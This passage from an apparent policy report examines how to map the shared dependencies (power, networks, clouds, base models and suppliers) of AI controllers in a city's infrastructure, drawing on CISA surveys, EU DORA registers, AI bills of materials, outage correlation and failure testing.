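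A computer can easily search a small graph, since 50 supports form only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. With 1,000 supports there are more than eight trillion sets of five, so an engineer would need a shortcut, such as repeatedly picking the support whose failure would stop the most additional controllers. This is fast but can miss a smaller set whose members do little harm individually. The search identifies groups of supports that a real cause could take down together, but somebody still has to estimate how often each cause occurs.

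### Site surveys and dependency tools

The most direct way to collect the data is to visit each site and ask. CISA's *Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2023) describes an assessment that the agency's advisers carry out with American site owners who request one. It covers the site's dependencies as well as its physical security.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities* analyses 3,174 of these surveys, carried out between 2011 and 2014. About 80% of the sites that relied on outside electricity had a backup source. Backup generators were present at 98% of communications sites and 88% of water treatment works, but only 44% of transmission substations, which more often had batteries. The median generator could run for 72 hours on the fuel at the site. The average was about 490 hours, but it was raised by counting generators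 that could run indefinitely as lasting a year.

About 85% of the sites with a generator used diesel. In a regional blackout, roughly half the generators would need more fuel by the end of the third day, and most of them would need it from the same depots and tankers. No single owner would see this problem without the other owners' answers. However, the sample consists of volunteers, and the data are more than ten years old. The analysis also covers only electricity, so it can't show what a site's AI needs.

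CISA (2024) describes a tool that puts this kind of information on a map. An analyst can select a site, see what it depends on and what depends on it, simulate its loss, and follow the effects in 12-hour steps. If nobody has surveyed the site, the tool fills in the typical dependencies for that type of site. Idaho National Laboratory has a similar system that stores infrastructure as nodes and dependencies as links (Idaho National Laboratory, *All Hazards Analysis*). It also models the timing of failures and presents ways to recover (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024).

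Steps of 12 hours are too coarse for AI controllers, because five of the six controllers in the example would get into trouble within the first step and their order would be lost. Typical profiles are also risky while AI is spreading. A profile of an ordinary waterworks probably lists power and chemicals, and an analyst who relied on it could miss that one plant now needs a hosted model every five minutes.

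Surveying everything would be slow and expensive, so *Critical infrastructure interdependencies Assessment*, by Frédéric Petit and Duane Verner in World Security Report, recommends studying a region as a whole first, then sending people only to the sites that matter most. This could miss a small supplier that nobody considers important, such as a company that handles sign-ins for several utilities. Petit and Lewis noted in 2016 that most tools worked in isolation and that analysts rarely included logical dependencies.

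American support for this work is shrinking. In August 2026 CISA told its field staff to stop offering six free assessments, including one on how organisations manage risks from their suppliers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Infrastructure Survey Tool isn't among the six. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) links the decision to budget cuts and a declining workforce. CISA says it is removing redundant questionnaires and directs operators to another one, which critics consider a poor replacement for a visit from an adviser. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the president's budget request for 2027 would cut $18.5 million, most of the budget, from the centre that develops software for analysing risks across industries. The same request includes $5 million for a national risk register.

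### Supplier registers in European finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing and communication services. According to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, firms submit the register at least once a year and rank every supplier, with lower numbers for those closer to the firm. The register also includes subcontractors, so DORA makes much of the second step a legal duty.

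Regulators collected the first registers in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. They used the registers to choose the suppliers that matter most to the whole financial sector, and ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the list of 19 companies on 18 November. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as large cloud companies, data-centre and network operators, and specialists in financial technology. The list includes Amazon and Google, but also the telephone company Orange and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models, although several host them. Oversight of the companies has been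 fully operational since January 2026, according to an article by the financial think tank Eurofi (2026), which names subcontracting as a subject for future work.

Registers that the European Central Bank collected from large banks before DORA show how concentrated such suppliers can be. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 30 companies received half of the banks' spending on critical outside services. The effective number of suppliers, measured by spending, was therefore at most 120, and may have been far lower because the 30 companies were unlikely to have equal shares.

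Even the figure of 120 may overstate diversity, as the count of three vendors did in the example. The average contract had four subcontractors, and different contracts may well share some of them. The banks also considered 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced to other companies difficult or impossible to move to a new supplier. Spending is an imperfect measure of dependence, since the failure of a cheap sign-in service can stop an expensive trading system.

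DORA's registers would be a good model for other industries, but the law covers only finance and doesn't require a waterworks to keep one. The registers may also miss technical details. A contract with a cloud company wouldn't necessarily show that its sign-in service relies on a database in another region, a dependency some AWS customers discovered in October 2025. A firm that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers may have no supplier contract to record.

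### Records of which AI products rest on which models

Ecosystem Graphs, which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published in 2023, addresses that last gap. It records datasets, models and applications, and links each one to whatever it was built from. In March 2023 it had 262 entries from 63 organisations, joined by 356 dependencies. A reader could trace Microsoft's Bing to OpenAI's GPT-4, for example. The chain ends at the product, so a reader can't see which utilities have bought it or what they use it for.

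An AI bill of materials, which lists everything in an AI product, including its base model, training data and software versions, could supply the missing information. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software parts lists, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024 respectively. If every vendor supplied such a list, the city could compare the lists to see whether vendors A, B and C had all adapted the same base model. If they had, the effective number of base models would be 1, even though the effective number of vendors is 3.

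This is still hard in practice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the tools for making these lists as immature, which limits operators' ability to see everything they depend on. The review also warns of "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval or any record. If an operator at the waterworks regularly asks a public chatbot about unusual readings, the plant has a new dependency that no vendor's list will contain.

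Records of origin can also miss similarity that has no known origin, such as the matching errors Kim and colleagues found in models from Google and Writer. A map based only on these records would show the models as independent, which could be misleading. Detecting the similarity requires comparing the models' errors.

### Finding shared supports from outages

Overlapping outages can expose a link that nobody had written down. Suppose two controllers each have 12 one-hour outages a year at random times. By chance, their outages would overlap about once in 30 years. If they overlap twice in one year, the controllers probably depend on something in common.

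The evidence is weaker when an analyst compares many controllers. With 100 controllers there are 4,950 pairs, and chance alone would produce about 160 overlaps a year, with two or three pairs overlapping twice. Exact start times help a great deal, because if the analyst counts only outages that begin within a minute of each other, chance produces fewer than three matches a year, and the odds that any pair matches twice are below one in a thousand.

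Financial firms in the EU now supply a lot of this kind of data. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, 29% of them caused by a failure at another company. Every affected firm files its own report, so a single failure can produce dozens of reports. This inflates the total but helps with mapping, because firms that report at the same time may share a supporting system.

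Reports rose in February 2025, when the euro area's main payment system failed, and again in April, during the Iberian blackout. In the blackout, the data centres of major banks and insurers kept running on generators, but many customers had no internet connection, and card terminals ran out of battery or lost their connection. A map of the banks' own power supplies would have made them look well prepared, because it would have left out the weak point, the connection to their customers, which the banks did not own.

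The published figures are totals without names, so outsiders can't use them to find particular links. They also leave out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified, because no final report had arrived in time. The European Supervisory Authorities plan to analyse the incident reports together with the DORA registers. This could improve both, since if several firms repeatedly failed together but the registers showed no common supplier, that would suggest a missing entry.

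An analyst can't use joint outages to find a shared support that has never failed. The Galaxy 4 satellite would have left no trace in its users' outage records before it failed in May 1998. Stocks and batteries also make links harder to find because they delay failures by different amounts. In the example, one network outage causes trouble at the waterworks after an hour and in the heating system after six, so an analyst looking for simultaneous failures could miss the connection. Other failures coincide because of a heatwave or a storm, and the controllers involved may not share a supporting system.

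### Switching supports off on purpose

Engineers can also cause an outage to see what stops. Netflix became known for this in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random, usually in working hours when staff can respond. Facebook's drills take whole data center regions offline. Each company can decide alone to run such a test, whereas the city would need six owners and several suppliers to agree on a date.

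The map can help choose the tests. In the example, the city would start with the mobile network and cloud 1, since losing either one can stop at least half of the controllers. It could first work through the loss on paper, then run the real control software in a simulator. After that, staff could disconnect each controller separately at a quiet hour, then all six together.

The length of a test matters as much as its breadth. A ten-minute disconnection would reveal only the problem with the delivery vehicles. The city would see all three requests for an engineer only if the test lasted more than six hours or staff ran down the stocks beforehand. Few owners would accept six hours without their AI on a live system, so much of this testing would probably have to be done in simulators. But a simulator includes only the links that somebody has put into it, so it is less useful for finding hidden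 ones.

Tests can measure how long a backup takes to start, which a map of links doesn't show. When the euro payment system failed in February 2025, its operators moved to a second site, but payments were unavailable for about ten hours, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. The move and the data checks took up part of that time. The cause was a storage component that failed in a way never seen before, so a drill in which staff switched off the first site might have gone well.

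DORA requires financial firms to test their resilience, but a firm's own tests can't show what happens when other firms lose the same supporting system too. AI researchers have mostly injected faults into single agents. Nobody appears to have published a test in which AI controllers with different owners lost a shared supporting system at the same time.

### What two research agendas ask for

*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, lists mapping as one of the open problems in preventing cascades. It uses a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and power, through models and data, to the agent that makes plans. Xing and Lin want researchers to trace how each layer depends on those below it and which paths a failure could take. They expect failures to travel upwards more often than downwards, because the upper layers need the lower ones.

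They also call for monitoring that covers several layers at once, because each layer's readings may look normal on their own while a pattern across layers shows that something is wrong. For example, a gradual change in the incoming data might lower a model's confidence and then alter the agent's decisions. Similarly, across a city, late readings at all six controllers would suggest a failing network, while one late reading at the waterworks would mean little. Their stack describes the layers of AI systems in general, though, and a map of a city would have to join many such stacks with different owners.

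Backups use computing power and energy, so Xing and Lin suggest reducing them when risk is low or energy is scarce. This is sensible for one system, but it could create a new hidden link between many. If a hundred controllers followed the rule, they would all reduce their backups during the same power shortage, shortly before they might need them. A map would have to record that these backups depend on the energy supply.

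Thapa and colleagues want operators to know which AI components they have, where each came from, how it has been modified, and which data, models, services and update channels it relies on. Operators should also know who can change a component, and how to isolate it or return to an earlier version. To recover from a faulty update, a city needs to know whom to call and whether the old version still exists. Thapa and colleagues also want regulators and operators to share information after an incident so that they can identify components that several operators use.

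Of the 226 sources the review covered, 157 were relevant to the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, but only 23 were relevant to how AI failures spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing such failures. Their review is about security, so many of its examples involve an attacker who tampers with a model or its data, but the list of components would be just as useful after an ordinary outage.

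### Objections to mapping

A map starts to go out of date as soon as it is drawn. If each link changes once every three years on average, about 28% of the entries will be wrong after one year. Monthly updates would reduce that to about 3%. The ECB's analysis of outsourcing used data that were nearly 14 months old when it appeared. Bank contracts may change slowly enough for that delay to be acceptable, but a model host can move its customers to a new version or another data centre without changing any contract. Owners could automate part of the work by logging which outside addresses their controllers contact. The logs would not show the systems behind those addresses, so suppliers would have to report changes to their own systems.

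Suppliers may refuse to list their subcontractors because the list could help competitors or prompt awkward questions from customers. Governments already handle some of this information under special rules. CISA's *Site Resources* mentions a programme that protects sensitive infrastructure information so that owners are more willing to share it. CISA (2021) allowed only federal analysts and advisers to access the map layer that shows service providers' territories.

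A trusted body could hold the full map and answer narrow questions. An owner might ask whether its main supplier and its backup share anything, and receive only a yes or no. The body would have to limit how many questions it answers, because someone who asked enough could reconstruct much of the map. Owners would also have to trust it to keep the data up to date, which may be difficult for an agency that is losing staff.

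The objection about attackers is more serious, because the smallest sets of supports that could stop half of a city's controllers are also a list of the best targets. Keeping the map secret reduces this danger but also reduces the benefit, since owners can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Publishing that many banks use Amazon would barely help an attacker, but publishing that five utilities use the same obscure sign-in company would be riskier. That is also the kind of link the five owners most need to learn about. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the effective number of suppliers at each layer and tell each owner privately about the links that affect it. Whoever held the full map would still have to protect it as carefully as the systems on it.

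Even a complete and current map wouldn't show how a learned controller behaves when somebody cuts one of its links. Two waterworks with the same network, cloud and time limit would have identical entries on the map, even if one held its dose steady when the readings stopped and the other opened the valve. Thapa and colleagues similarly argue that bills of materials can show where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it, but can't prove that it behaves safely. They recommend combining these records with behavioural tests and limits on what the AI can do.

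The map could include the results of those tests. For each link, the owner would record the date of the last disconnection, the software version and what the controller did. Untested links would count as unsafe in the search for the smallest sets, much as Texan grid planners assume the worst about data centres with unknown trip settings. After a model update, the entry would return to "untested" until somebody disconnected the controller again.
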